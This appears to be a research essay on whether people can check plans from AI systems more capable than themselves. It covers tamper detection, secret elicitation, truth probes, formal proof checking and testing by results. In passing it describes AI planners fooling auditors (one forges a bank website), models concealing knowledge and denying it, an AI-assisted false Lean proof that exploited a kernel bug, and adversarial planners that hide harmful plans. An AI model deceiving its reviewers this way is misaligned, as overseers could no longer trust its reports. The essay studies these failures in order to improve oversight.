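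Another dataset, closer to reviewing plans, consisted of stories by GPT-4 in which an AI system describes how it will reach a profit target. Some of these systems plan to fool the auditor, for instance by forging the bank's website. The best method looked for internal signs of cases in which the auditor's checks disagreed, since disagreement suggests that someone has tampered with part of the evidence, but it was still far from perfect. Some methods that learned only from trustworthy cases tended to rank faked successes above real ones. On a third dataset, about whether computer code was correct, the new methods did worse than the simple baselines.

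Roger and colleagues built the tampering into the data, so it may contain patterns that real tampering would lack. Also, no system was searching for ways to evade their detectors, as the SmartVault would be.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tried the broader approach of flagging any case in which a model's internal processing looked very different from its processing of training cases. This worked well on some tasks, but no detector worked across all the models and tasks.

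### Getting models to say what they know

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained to keep a secret while using it. One hinted at a word it would never say, and another fitted its advice to the user's gender but denied knowing it. A separate AI system then tried to guess each secret. The most effective technique was to start the model's reply with words such as "My secret is" and let it continue. Reading the model's internal calculations also helped, but less.

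Planted secrets may be unusually easy to find, so *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) used Chinese models that their developers had trained to censor topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The researchers wrote 90 test questions with more than 1,500 associated facts. When they asked each question ten times, one model revealed 26% of the facts. After training on honest answers about unrelated subjects, it revealed 73%. That training contained none of the facts, so the model must already have known them. The censored models could also spot their own false answers nearly as well as an uncensored model could, when told that another model had written them. No method removed all the falsehoods.

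This is good evidence that models can have knowledge that their answers leave out, and that fairly simple methods can extract much of it. But people already knew these facts and had written about them at length, so the models had probably seen them stated plainly in their training data, whereas nobody has written an accurate account of a theft that no person could detect. Casademunt and colleagues also think some of their best methods worked by weakening the model's ability to hide things. That wouldn't help with a human simulator, which gives the answer a person would give rather than hiding one.

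Experiments with *probes* come closer to the reporter problem. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal calculations and estimates, for example, whether a statement is true. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) notes that a probe trained only on honest answers cannot distinguish the correct answer from the answer the model gives, because the two are always the same in its training data. The researchers recommend adding examples in which the model deceives, but people can label those only if they already know the truth.

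*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports results that support the same conclusion. Probes scored above 0.95 on the kind of statement they were trained on (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), but they failed to detect lies that models told to please the user. A probe trained on every kind of statement did well on all of them, so a general signal of truth seems to exist, at least for the kinds of statement the researchers knew to include.

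Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested whether methods for finding the truth still work when something else stands out more. They gave a model right and wrong solutions to math problems and, in some tests, had a character in the prompt agree with one of the solutions, chosen at random. They tried to identify the right solutions with probes trained on easier questions and with methods that need no labels. No method was reliable across this and the paper's other tests, and the methods did worse as the distraction became more noticeable. A method that follows the character's opinion makes the same mistake as a human simulator.

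Developers could also tell a model how reliable its evaluator is. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) had a model judge users' answers to one-digit sums. The model earned 1 point for rejecting a wrong answer and between 0.5 and 1.5 for accepting one, and a label in each prompt showed how easily the evaluator could be misled. When tested with a label for a perfectly strict evaluator, which it had never seen in training, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels. Results varied widely, and in three of the nine training runs the model kept its habit of agreeing with users. The labels also had to describe the evaluator's errors accurately, which SmartVault reviewers couldn't do for tricks they had never noticed.

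### Asking for results that are easy to see

Reviewers could avoid much of this difficulty by asking only for plans whose results they can easily observe. An owner who doubts the footage can take the diamond out of the vault and have a jeweler test it. Tricks with the cameras won't affect the test if the system can't influence the jeweler or her instruments. Christiano and his coauthors accept that people could avoid systems that choose incomprehensible plans for their predicted results, but they worry that such systems will be so useful that someone will deploy them anyway.

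Limiting review to visible results would exclude many of the plans people most want help with. Reviewers can't inspect the final result of a plan to keep the diamond safe for 50 years until the 50 years are over, and finding the diamond in place today doesn't show that it will be there tomorrow. A medicine whose harm takes decades to appear poses the same problem, unless reviewers know some early sign of the harm. Reviewers would also have to reject any plan that gave the system control over the means of checking, such as the network that carries the jeweler's report. They would have to reject plans that allow no second try after a failure too, such as the nanotechnology and pivotal acts in MIRI's list.

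People also learn little about a plan's other effects from a result that is easy to observe. Christiano and his coauthors imagine AI systems building a factory in Tanzania that is too complicated for people to understand. Reviewers could count the goods leaving it without knowing whether it was also making tiny drones to kill people. To approve the factory on more than trust, they would need something like an honest reporter. Christiano and his coauthors think it might only have to answer plain questions, such as whether people are safe, because better-informed people could later settle the harder questions about what to want.

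## Choosing an air conditioner: is checking easier than making?

In *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds* (April 2022), the AI safety researcher John Wentworth uses an air conditioner as an example of a product with a fault that buyers miss, even though it seems easy to tell whether a room gets cooler. He searched Amazon for the best-rated new model. Customers had given it 4.7 stars out of 5, and none of the reviews he saw mentioned what he considered its main fault.

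The machine stands in the room, with a single hose leading to the window. It cools some of the room's air by pumping heat into the rest, which it blows out through the hose. Warm outdoor air then leaks into the house through gaps to replace the air blown out. A machine with two hoses avoids this by using outdoor air to carry the heat away. Wentworth argued that people feel the cold air in front of the machine and don't blame it for the warm air coming in elsewhere, so manufacturers have little reason to add a second hose.

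He expected the same of AI. Developers would fix the faults that people noticed, and the others would remain no matter how long the developers had to experiment. A system far more capable than any company would also be far better at looking good without being good.

Christiano, whose reply to Yudkowsky came out two months later, agreed that people can paper over faults in AI systems but thought the air conditioner was a poor example. The air leaving through the hose is much hotter than the outdoor air that replaces it, so the machine still removes heat overall. He estimated the loss with a simple formula:

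share of cooling lost = (outdoor − indoor temperature) ÷ (exhaust − indoor temperature)

If it is 90°F outdoors and 80°F indoors, and the exhaust is 130°F, the loss is 10 ÷ 50, or 20%. He suspected that real exhaust was cooler and estimated the loss at 25–30%. Many buyers might accept that loss for a machine that is easier to set up. He was also uneasy that Wentworth had trusted a clever argument over many buyers' reported experience without exploring the conflict.

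### Testing the machine with a cardboard hose

Christiano could point to two professional checks. Wirecutter, a product review site, had run the same machine with one hose and with two and found little difference. But its testers had measured the temperature only within six feet of the machine, so their readings would hardly reflect warm air leaking into the rest of the house.

The other check was the US government's efficiency rating, which does count the leaking air. But 80% of the rating comes from a test in which the outdoor air is only 3°F warmer than the indoor air, so the leak does little harm. Christiano agreed that this favored single-hose machines, though he pointed out that the officials clearly knew about the leak. Anyone who relied on the rating would still have underestimated the leak's effect.

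Wentworth's *Preregistration* (2022) described a test he planned to run and specified the measure in advance. In 2019 he had bought a single-hose air conditioner without knowing that single-hose machines existed. He planned to add a second hose made of cardboard, run the machine in a bedroom on a hot day, and record how much cooler the room was than the outdoors. He was about 90% confident that this difference would be at least 50% larger with two hoses, and his median guess was that it would double. Christiano's estimate implied an increase of 33–43%.

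Wentworth's *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* (2022) reports that both of them had predicted too much on the agreed measure.

| Measure | One hose | Two hoses | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room cooler than outdoors, low fan | 20.6°F | 22.7°F | 10% |
| Room cooler than outdoors, high fan | 18.7°F | 22.2°F | 19% |
| Room cooler than with the machine off, high fan | 2.6°F | 5.1°F | 96% |

The last row comes from an analysis Wentworth added later. With the air conditioner off, the bedroom was already 13.1°F cooler than outdoors, perhaps because neighboring rooms were cool or because the bedroom warmed up slowly. The air conditioner therefore did not cause most of the temperature difference he had planned to measure. He instead compared the room's temperature with the air conditioner on and off, and concluded that the second hose roughly doubled the cooling.

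He told readers to be suspicious of an analysis chosen after seeing the data, and the result does depend on which analysis is used. The outdoor temperature fell during the test with the machine off, and Wentworth's comparison does not adjust for this. Subtracting 13.1°F from each figure in the first two rows gives a gain of about 60% on the high fan setting and 28% on the low one.

Christiano at first kept his estimate of 25–30%, then raised it to 35–40% because of humidity. He also found two mistakes in his original reasoning that cancelled out. One was overlooking how much extra outdoor air a house takes in, which another commenter had pointed out. Christiano at first couldn't see why this would matter, but soon accepted it. He took this as a small example of his general view, since he hadn't thought of the point himself but could recognize it once someone made it. Wentworth concluded that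 the first measure anyone picks probably won't measure what they intended.

### What buyers could tell

The test couldn't show whether buyers would have wanted a second hose. Wentworth estimated that one would cost at most $20 on a $300–500 machine, and thought any sensible buyer who understood the problem would pay that. A commenter who had designed consumer products replied that a bigger box can raise shipping costs, and that the single-hose machine had cooled the bedroom well enough, to about 66°F on a day of about 86°F.

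Another commenter found that a large Dutch online shop labeled 694 models by number of hoses, and only 3 of them had two. Dutch buyers may use an air conditioner for only a few days a year, so the commenter thought the market was giving people what they need. But a commenter who had worked on US efficiency rules thought buyers were making a mistake. A second hose might add 15% to the price of a $200 machine and 25% to its cooling, so people could save money by buying a smaller machine with two hoses. The Dutch figures fit both explanations.

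Laboratory tests haven't settled the matter either. The testing site RTINGS, in its *Black+Decker BPACT12HWT Air Conditioner Review*, calls the single hose "a detriment to performance and efficiency" but notes that it makes the machine more compact. RTINGS also tested a two-hose machine for its *Whynter Elite ARC-122DS Air Conditioner Review* and did not find the full efficiency advantage expected.

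Buyers can therefore check that a machine cools their bedroom, but they can't easily check how much better a slightly different machine would have done. Nobody in the dispute suggested they could have built a better one. Even if Wentworth is right about the hose, the episode shows only that checking can be hard, which is consistent with Christiano's general claim that checking is easier than making.

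### Where checking takes less work

Christiano's examples of that claim come from research and engineering. A mediocre computer scientist can recognize an important new idea without being able to come up with one. Confirming that quantum mechanics explains known experiments is far easier than inventing the theory. People can test a computer chip without knowing how to build one. He also said that checking software is easier than writing it if the reviewer can run it and the author supplies explanations and good tests, but that judging a machine learning paper usually takes more data than the paper contains.

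Jan Leike's *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) uses the same principle to defend OpenAI's plan to have AI systems do safety research while people evaluate it. Leike notes that sports fans can tell who is playing well without being able to play, and shoppers can compare smartphones they couldn't make. His best numbers come from NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. Writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours and reviewing it takes about 12, yet separate committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time.

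That figure is less impressive than it sounds. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time, because they would both reject most of them. Agreement also doesn't show that the committees were right, since both could have made the same mistake. But the reviews clearly carried some information, and took about a hundredth of the work.

The comparison changes when an AI system does the writing. Martin Monperrus, who writes about software, notes that AI can now produce a full paper in minutes while reviewers still need hours, and advises "never pair an infinite producer with a finite checker". If a system wrote a paper every ten minutes, one day's output would need 1,728 hours of review at the NeurIPS rate. A person would still find it easier to check a paper than to write one, but the reviewers would fall behind within an hour.

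In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) proposed having AI systems help with the checking. For example, people can't find all the bugs in a large program written by a language model, but a second model can point to a line and an input that makes it fail, and a person can confirm the bug. In one experiment, people who received a model's criticisms found about 50% more flaws in written answers. Once people trust an assistant on work they can check, they can use it to judge harder work, then train a better assistant on that work, and so on. Leike said a central unsolved problem was knowing when a task had become too hard for the assistant to be trustworthy.

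### Confirming a fault and showing there is none

Leike's example depends on someone reporting the bug. The mathematics of checking explains why confirming that no bug exists is much harder.

As with sudoku, every "yes" answer to a problem in NP has a short proof. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit primes. Recovering the primes from their product is practically impossible, but anyone given the primes can check them in a split second by multiplying.

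A reported security hole works the same way. Suppose a program accepts any 64-bit number, and someone claims that one particular number opens the administrator's account. A reviewer can check by entering the number. The claim that *no* number opens the account can be much harder to check. A single number that opens it would refute the claim, but there may be no short proof that the claim is true, and trying all 18 quintillion or so 64-bit numbers at a billion per second would take about 585 years. Problems like this, in which every "no" answer has a short proof but a "yes" answer may not, belong to a class called co-NP.

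Similarly, the hospital manager could confirm a report of the forgotten allergy script by opening the script, but she couldn't easily confirm that there were no others like it.

She might not have to search everything. If a program has no code that can open the administrator's account, a reviewer can rule out the security hole without trying any numbers. Some programs come with a formal proof that a computer can check. Co-NP describes the worst case, and a cooperative planner can often avoid it by producing something simple.

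A plan that has to survive other people's reactions is even harder to check. A reviewer needs to know that it includes a response to whatever rivals do, another to whatever they do next, and so on. If rivals have five options at each of ten stages, there are almost 10 million possible sequences. Deciding whether a player can force a win in a game of limited length is the same kind of problem, and it belongs to PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. To check that a first move wins, the reviewer also needs a reply to everything the opponent might do afterward.

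Even so, a weak checker can sometimes verify such claims by asking a powerful but untrusted system a series of random questions, as computer scientists discovered in 1990. Proposals for debate between AI systems build on a similar idea.

These classes apply only to problems that someone has stated exactly. Wentworth gives the example of choosing the refrigerator that best serves his long-term values. He couldn't check a mathematical proof that one model was best, because he couldn't tell whether the proof described his values correctly. A faster computer wouldn't help, because he has no exact statement of those values.

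### Sending back anything unclear

Wentworth thinks people believe checking is easier than making because they mostly notice problems like those in NP, where solutions are easy to check by definition. People are also most willing to hand these problems to someone else. His counterexample is computer programs that eventually stop. They are easy to write, but no method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

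Christiano replied that this compares making one easy example with judging every difficult one. If he asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall, anyone can make a twelve-inch pile. If someone brings him one that is 6.000001 inches tall, he doesn't need better measuring equipment, because he can ask for a taller pile. Similarly, a reviewer who can't tell whether a program will stop can send it back and ask for a clearer one.

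This is a good response to plans that are visibly unclear, and it gives a helpful planner a reason to write simple ones. It also rules out any good plan that nobody can make clear. But, as Wentworth pointed out, an adversarial planner will look for a harmful plan that seems obviously fine rather than submit one that looks too close to call.

Christiano answered that someone else could then point out the trick, and the reviewer would see it. He challenged Wentworth to give an example of software with a security hole that is hard to confirm even after someone has described it. Wentworth replied that people would rarely notice such cases even if they were common. He suggested looking at contests for deliberately confusing programs, and at juries, which often fail to reach the right verdict even after lawyers on both sides have pointed out the flaws in each other's case. A commenter doubted the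 jury example because juries can be unreliable for other reasons.

The challenge strongly supports Christiano's view when it comes to reported faults, but it leaves open how a reviewer learns that every fault has been reported. Suppose a program has 50 faults and a critic finds 80% of the remaining ones in each round of checking. After three rounds, fewer than one is left on average. But if the critic can't recognize five of the faults, those five will remain after any number of rounds, and the critic will eventually report that it found nothing.

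Wentworth and Christiano also disagreed about how much it would help to have better reviewers. In a 2022 discussion, another participant imagined that 2²⁰⁰ possible proposals for making AI safe would look promising to a reviewer, but only 2¹⁰⁰ of them would work. A promising proposal picked at random would almost certainly fail. Wentworth thought this problem would remain until reviewers were nearly perfect. Christiano objected that, by the same reasoning, we should distrust nearly everything persuasive that people write. Wentworth answered that human authors know how they arrived at their ideas, and can be trusted partly for that reason.

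We can therefore infer little from the count about a planner that is trying to be right, because such a planner doesn't pick at random from everything that looks good. But the count is a serious reason to worry about a planner that developers have trained only to win approval. Christiano accepts that fooling a reviewer is easier than doing good work when the review is short, but he thinks good work quickly becomes the easier option when reviews are long and well-informed critics take part.

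### Easier, easy and good enough

In 2024 Wentworth wrote that most of his disagreement with Christiano about AI came down to whether checking is generally easy. Looking at things in his house such as his chair, keyboard and refrigerator, he guessed that most were worse than they needed to be in ways he hadn't noticed. For instance, he might sit at a badly arranged desk for hours without realizing why his neck hurt. A commenter who shares Christiano's view answered that to gain from other people's work, people only need checking it to be easier than doing it themselves, and that Wentworth could still judge a chair more easily than he could build one.

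Checking is usually easier than making, but there are exceptions. Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, notes that checking someone else's data-processing program can take as long as writing a new one. Checking every fact in an essay can take longer than writing it, and anyone can invent a diet in a minute that would take years to test. Leike adds that if reviewers can't safely run a program because they suspect it contains an attack, writing their own might be easier than finding the hidden flaw.

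The stronger claim that checking is *easy* is false even for some ordinary goods. Leike himself mentions nutritional supplements, which often don't contain what their labels promise. Buyers would need laboratory equipment to check the contents, so they can only take the pills and see how they feel.

Neither claim settles whether people can check the property that matters well enough. A company could properly check a data-processing program even if that took as long as writing it, by having a second person write another version and comparing the results. But a buyer can compare two phones in minutes and still have no idea whether one of them secretly records conversations. Wentworth says the plan of handing safety research to AI fails if people's survival depends on even one property they can't check. People would then be in danger even if Christiano's claim were true of every other property.

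I think he is right about this, unless people have some protection that doesn't depend on the check, such as a limit on the damage the system could do.

 

Reviewers can also prepare before a plan arrives. Wei points out that preparation, such as writing an answer key or a set of tests, can make a task much easier to check. Wentworth's bedroom test shows the limits of preparation. He chose his measure carefully in advance, but it mostly recorded how cool the room already was. He found this out only because he had also measured the room with the machine off.

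## Proofs, storm forecasts and gene drives: checking without understanding

A reviewer's own ability matters least in mathematics, because a computer can check a finished proof. In late 2026 people used computer checking to confirm AI-written results that they had been unable to find themselves, including one that nobody had read in full.

One result concerned multiplying matrices (grids of numbers), which computers do constantly. The school method for two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ operations. In 1969 Volker Strassen reduced this to about n^2.81, and by 2024 others had reached about n^2.371. According to Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026), many researchers expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2. On November 24, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that it is exactly 9/4. For n = 10,000, ignoring constant factors, the school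 method takes a trillion operations and the best possible method about a billion.

People could follow part of this work. In October, OpenAI had released the proof that 9/4 is achievable, and several mathematicians soon found their own proofs of it. Shpilka (2026), in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4*, also gave an explicit algorithm. The proof that no method can do better is 111 pages long and depends on other new papers, so specialists will need time to work through it. But the release included a version of the exponent result in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check.

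### How a computer checks a proof

A Lean proof divides an argument into steps so small that a program can check each one. If a proof has already established that the square of every even number is even, and that 6 is even, the program will accept a step that concludes that 36 is even. If the proof had established only that 6 is a whole number, the program would reject that step, because the rule applies only to even numbers. Every step must rest on earlier steps or on a few basic assumptions called axioms.

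The program that tests the steps is the *kernel*, and it is small compared with the rest of Lean. It checks every proof by the same rules, whoever wrote it, so an adversarial planner gains nothing from knowing what human reviewers tend to overlook. It is also fast. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that one kernel can check all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, in about 100 seconds.

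On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and someone who read a line every second for eight hours a day would need almost 600 days to read it all. The next day, the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that it was correct. By then dozens of people had compiled the code, and several checkers written in different programming languages had accepted it.

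Understanding the proof will take much longer. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist who finished his own computer check on November 21, has been writing a guide to the proof with help from AI systems. The second draft, described in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), has 265 pages and still relies on thirteen statements it does not prove. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge's written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

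### What people still have to check

Lean can verify that a proof proves a statement, but people have to decide whether the statement means what they think it does. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who teaches Lean, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard's two-line version looks right but allows zero, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample.

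Nobody could prove that version, so people would notice the mistake. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous. If someone accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, the theorem would apply to no numbers, and Lean would accept a very short proof of it.

OpenAI's matrix work implies a minimum size for any circuit that can tell whether a list contains repeats. The website Go Check Yourself checked this result for this kind of mistake. The claim would be empty if no such circuit existed, so *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) includes a formal construction of a working one. The site also rebuilt OpenAI's Lean proof of the exponent, and two separate kernels accepted it.

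The formal statement of that exponent is short enough for a person to read. Maier read it and noticed that it covers methods that add, subtract and multiply, whereas OpenAI's paper also allows division, so the computer has checked slightly less than the paper proves. This hardly matters for the exponent, since Strassen showed in 1973 that division doesn't help for most number systems.

Other statements are much harder to read. The classification of finite simple groups is a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, and an AI system at the company Axiom has proved it in Lean. The definitions needed to understand the formal statement take up about 5,600 lines. When Buzzard wrote his post, he had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups. He thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that the system had proved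 it.

A reviewer can also mistake what a check covers. About 38 of 290 OpenAI results released with Lean code in October had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem, as Xena points out, and OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

### How far to trust the checker

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, written to trick the user or exploit bugs. This is close to the difference between a fallible planner and an adversarial one, and the manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious group. For those, it recommends that someone trustworthy first write down the theorem. A tool called Comparator then confirms that the submitted proof proves exactly that theorem, using only permitted axioms, and runs it through several proof-checking kernels. Comparator isolates the submitted code, which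 could otherwise tamper with the computer doing the checking.

Kernels can have bugs too. In July 2026, Lean's official kernel accepted an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about whole numbers. The false proof exploited a bug in the kernel and also got past an old version of an independent checker, which had an unrelated bug. Developers had a fix ready an hour after the report, according to de Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026).

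Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival proof system Isabelle, took this as evidence against relying on extra checkers. In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he wrote that he knew of no case in which an extra checker had caught a false proof that the main kernel had accepted. De Moura replied that an attacker had needed two different bugs in two programs. He added that the independent checker caught every other kernel bug that an OpenAI researcher then found with the help of AI. This answers much of Paulson's objection, but people had gone looking for these bugs, and his point was about false proofs that had slipped through.

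Lean's developers have since added kernels with their own proofs of correctness. Breitner, who created one of them, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit Lean's bugs unless someone asked it to.

The mathematician Benjamin Friedman believes results checked in Lean, but in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) he calls doing so "basically an appeal to authority". He is right that most people who accept the Riemann proof rely on other people's reports. But they are also relying on programs that anyone can rerun, and they don't have to trust the planner.

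### Explanations that the computer did not check

A planner that submits a formal proof will often also submit a readable explanation, and reviewers may assume that the computer has checked both. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra an argument that had the wrong factors for a polynomial and asked it to translate the argument into Lean. The model returned a valid proof with the correct factors. Someone who saw only that the Lean version had passed could have concluded that the original argument was sound.

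Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. One estimate in the paper requires control over four extra derivatives of a function, but the closest estimate in the Lean code requires five and uses a different calculation. They say the Lean code doesn't guarantee that the paper's argument is right, though they don't claim the argument is wrong.

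This matters because people would choose among plans by reading their explanations. A formal check can show that a database program preserves every record without showing that the planner's account of why the hospital needs the program is true.

### When the answer key is wrong

Physicists often can't supply a formal proof, but they can compare a calculation with one that an expert has already done. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from specialists and converted the answers to numbers that a model couldn't easily guess, so that a computer could grade them. A leading expert could solve a typical problem in about a day. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50, for less than $3 each on average.

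Astra's score was lower at first because Chandra and colleagues had marked several other answers wrong. They then consulted the experts who had written the problems, and the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions. After the experts corrected these errors, all of those answers turned out to be right. The experts had probably missed the errors when working alone, but could confirm them once a conflicting answer gave them a reason to look. This supports Christiano's point that people can recognize a mistake after someone else points to it.

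Wrong answer keys are common in physics tests of AI systems. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists examined answers that graders had rejected. On three tests made from existing exercises, they attributed 148 of 152 rejections to errors in the question, the official solution or the grading, and only 4 to errors by the model. One automatic grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the official answer was written in the equivalent form √6P/18.

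These audits could find good answers that graders had rejected, but they weren't designed to find bad answers that graders had accepted. On those three tests, Ansari and colleagues examined only questions on which all of a model's attempts had been marked wrong. If a model and an answer key had made the same mistake, nobody would have rechecked the question. Comparing a planner's work with an expert's is therefore most useful when the two are unlikely to make the same mistakes. It also requires an expert who can do the work, which rules out the plans people would most want from a superhuman planner.

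### Checking by results

Weather forecasters can check a prediction by comparing it with the weather that follows. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025. According to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), Google DeepMind's model makes three-day forecasts that are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, and the center ranks it among its best tools.

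Forecasters can check the model without understanding how it works. They record where it predicts a storm will be, wait up to five days, and measure how far away the storm actually was. They can score other forecasts of the same storm in the same way, which gives them a baseline, something Wentworth's bedroom test nearly lacked. The hurricane specialist Michael Lowry did this in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) for storms up to September 6. The DeepMind model predicted the storms' paths better than the center's official forecasts, by up to 30% at five days, and their strength about as well.

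A record like this is good evidence about ordinary storms but weaker evidence about rare ones. If something has worked in n independent trials in a row, the highest failure rate reasonably consistent with the record is about 3 ÷ n, the rate at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time. After 300 successes, the failure rate could still be 1%. It would take about 3 million successes to show that it was below one in a million. Forecasts of the same storm aren't independent, so a hundred forecasts of one hurricane provide much less evidence than one forecast each of a hundred hurricanes.

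The record is weaker still against an adversarial planner, which could forecast honestly for years and lie once, when it mattered.

With drugs, people can test the product instead of relying on the designer's record. Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 71 patients either the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. On average, patients on the highest dose could then breathe out 98 milliliters more air than at the start, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20 milliliters less. Each of those groups had fewer than 20 people, and the margins of error overlapped, so the result justified a larger trial but not approval. Insilico announced in September 2026 that the first patient in that trial had received a dose. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well.

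Each stage of drug testing exposes more people to the drug, and goes ahead only if the previous stage went well. Rare harms can still go undetected. If a side effect affects one patient in 1,000, a trial that gives the drug to 1,000 people has about a 37% chance of having no cases.

### What these checks need

People can make these checks without being able to write the proof, forecast the storm or design the drug. But the checks depend on conditions that many plans don't meet.

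| Check | Specification or measure | Time to a result | Repetitions | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Exact formal statement | About a day | None needed, because a proof covers every case | Mathematicians reject the proof |
| AI storm forecast | Distance from the storm's real position | Up to five days | Many storms | Forecasters still have other models |
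| Rentosertib trials | Lung capacity compared with a placebo | 12 weeks for the 2025 trial, years for approval | Dozens of patients, then more | Some volunteers may suffer, but doctors can stop the trial |

A plan doesn't need to score well in every column. The Riemann proof needs no repetitions because its specification is exact, and drug trials can proceed slowly because doctors limit how many people are at risk. Checking is harder when a plan lacks several of these conditions at once, because one can no longer make up for another.

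### Releasing gene-drive mosquitoes

Suppose a superhuman planner proposes to fight malaria, which kills about 600,000 people a year, by releasing mosquitoes with a *gene drive*. A mosquito normally passes each copy of a gene to about half its offspring. A gene drive cuts the matching chromosome and copies itself into the gap, so nearly all offspring inherit it.

A short calculation shows how fast a gene drive can spread. Let p be the share of gene copies in the population that lack the drive. If mosquitoes mate at random, a newborn gets two copies without the drive with probability p². If the drive always copies itself and does the mosquito no harm, only those newborns will pass on copies that lack it, so p becomes p² in the next generation. When 1% of gene copies start with the drive, p is 0.99. After eight generations, which take less than a year in mosquitoes, p is 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 0.08,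 and the drive is in about 92% of copies. An ordinary gene with no advantage would still be at about 1%.

A drive can also shrink the population. Kyrou, Hammond and colleagues (2018) built one that makes female mosquitoes sterile if they inherit two copies. They introduced it into two cages of 600 mosquitoes, where it initially made up 12.5% of the copies of the target gene. Within 7 to 11 generations every mosquito carried the drive, and both populations died out.

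Reviewers could repeat this experiment without understanding how the planner chose its design. It would show how quickly the drive spreads and what it does to the mosquitoes that carry it, but it could easily miss rare events. Suppose one mosquito in a million is born with a mutation that stops the drive from cutting but leaves the target gene working. About 6,000 mosquitoes live in a 600-mosquito cage over ten generations, so the chance of seeing the mutation is about 0.6%. A wild population of ten million would produce about ten such mosquitoes in every generation, and they would have more descendants than the others. The population might then recover.

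A trial on a remote island would come much closer to real conditions. The mosquitoes would face real weather and predators, and researchers could count mosquitoes and malaria cases over several years. Connolly and colleagues (2021) identified 46 plausible ways a release in West Africa could cause harm, for example to animals that eat mosquitoes or by making room for other disease carriers. Researchers could use such a list to decide what to measure on the island, but they would be less likely to notice a harm that nobody had listed, like the ozone damage from Midgley's refrigerant.

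Some effects would appear only after a release on the African mainland. The island may lack a predator or a closely related mosquito that matters elsewhere. People who lived without malaria for a decade might lose some of their immunity and fall seriously ill if it came back. Researchers also have only a few suitable islands and one mainland, so they couldn't compare hundreds of releases as doctors compare patients.

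The drive might spread beyond the island during the trial. Noble and colleagues (2018) found in mathematical models that a small number of mosquitoes with an effective drive could spread it through a population and then into others that rarely mix with it. If a boat carried a few mosquitoes to the mainland, the drive could spread there before reviewers had approved a full release.

People could undo some of the effects. Taxiarchi and colleagues (2021) stopped a drive in caged mosquitoes by adding mosquitoes with a protein that disables the drive's cutting enzyme. If a population had died out, people could bring in wild mosquitoes from elsewhere. But using either remedy in the wild would be another large ecological intervention, and people would have to notice the problem in time. Neither would cure an illness someone had already caught or bring back another species that had disappeared in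 the meantime.

The plan therefore has a measurable goal, fewer malaria cases, but no measure that covers all its possible harms. Feedback would be slow, there would be few chances to repeat the release, and a failure could be only partly reversed. Reviewers can still learn a lot by testing in cages and then on an island, and each year of caution also means more deaths from malaria. But at some point they would have to approve a release without having tested one like it. Whether it is acceptable to wipe out a mosquito population is a separate question.

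### Proving that a plan is safe

If people can't test a release safely, they might be able to prove something about it beforehand. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose extending proof to the physical world. In their approach, a *world model* describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

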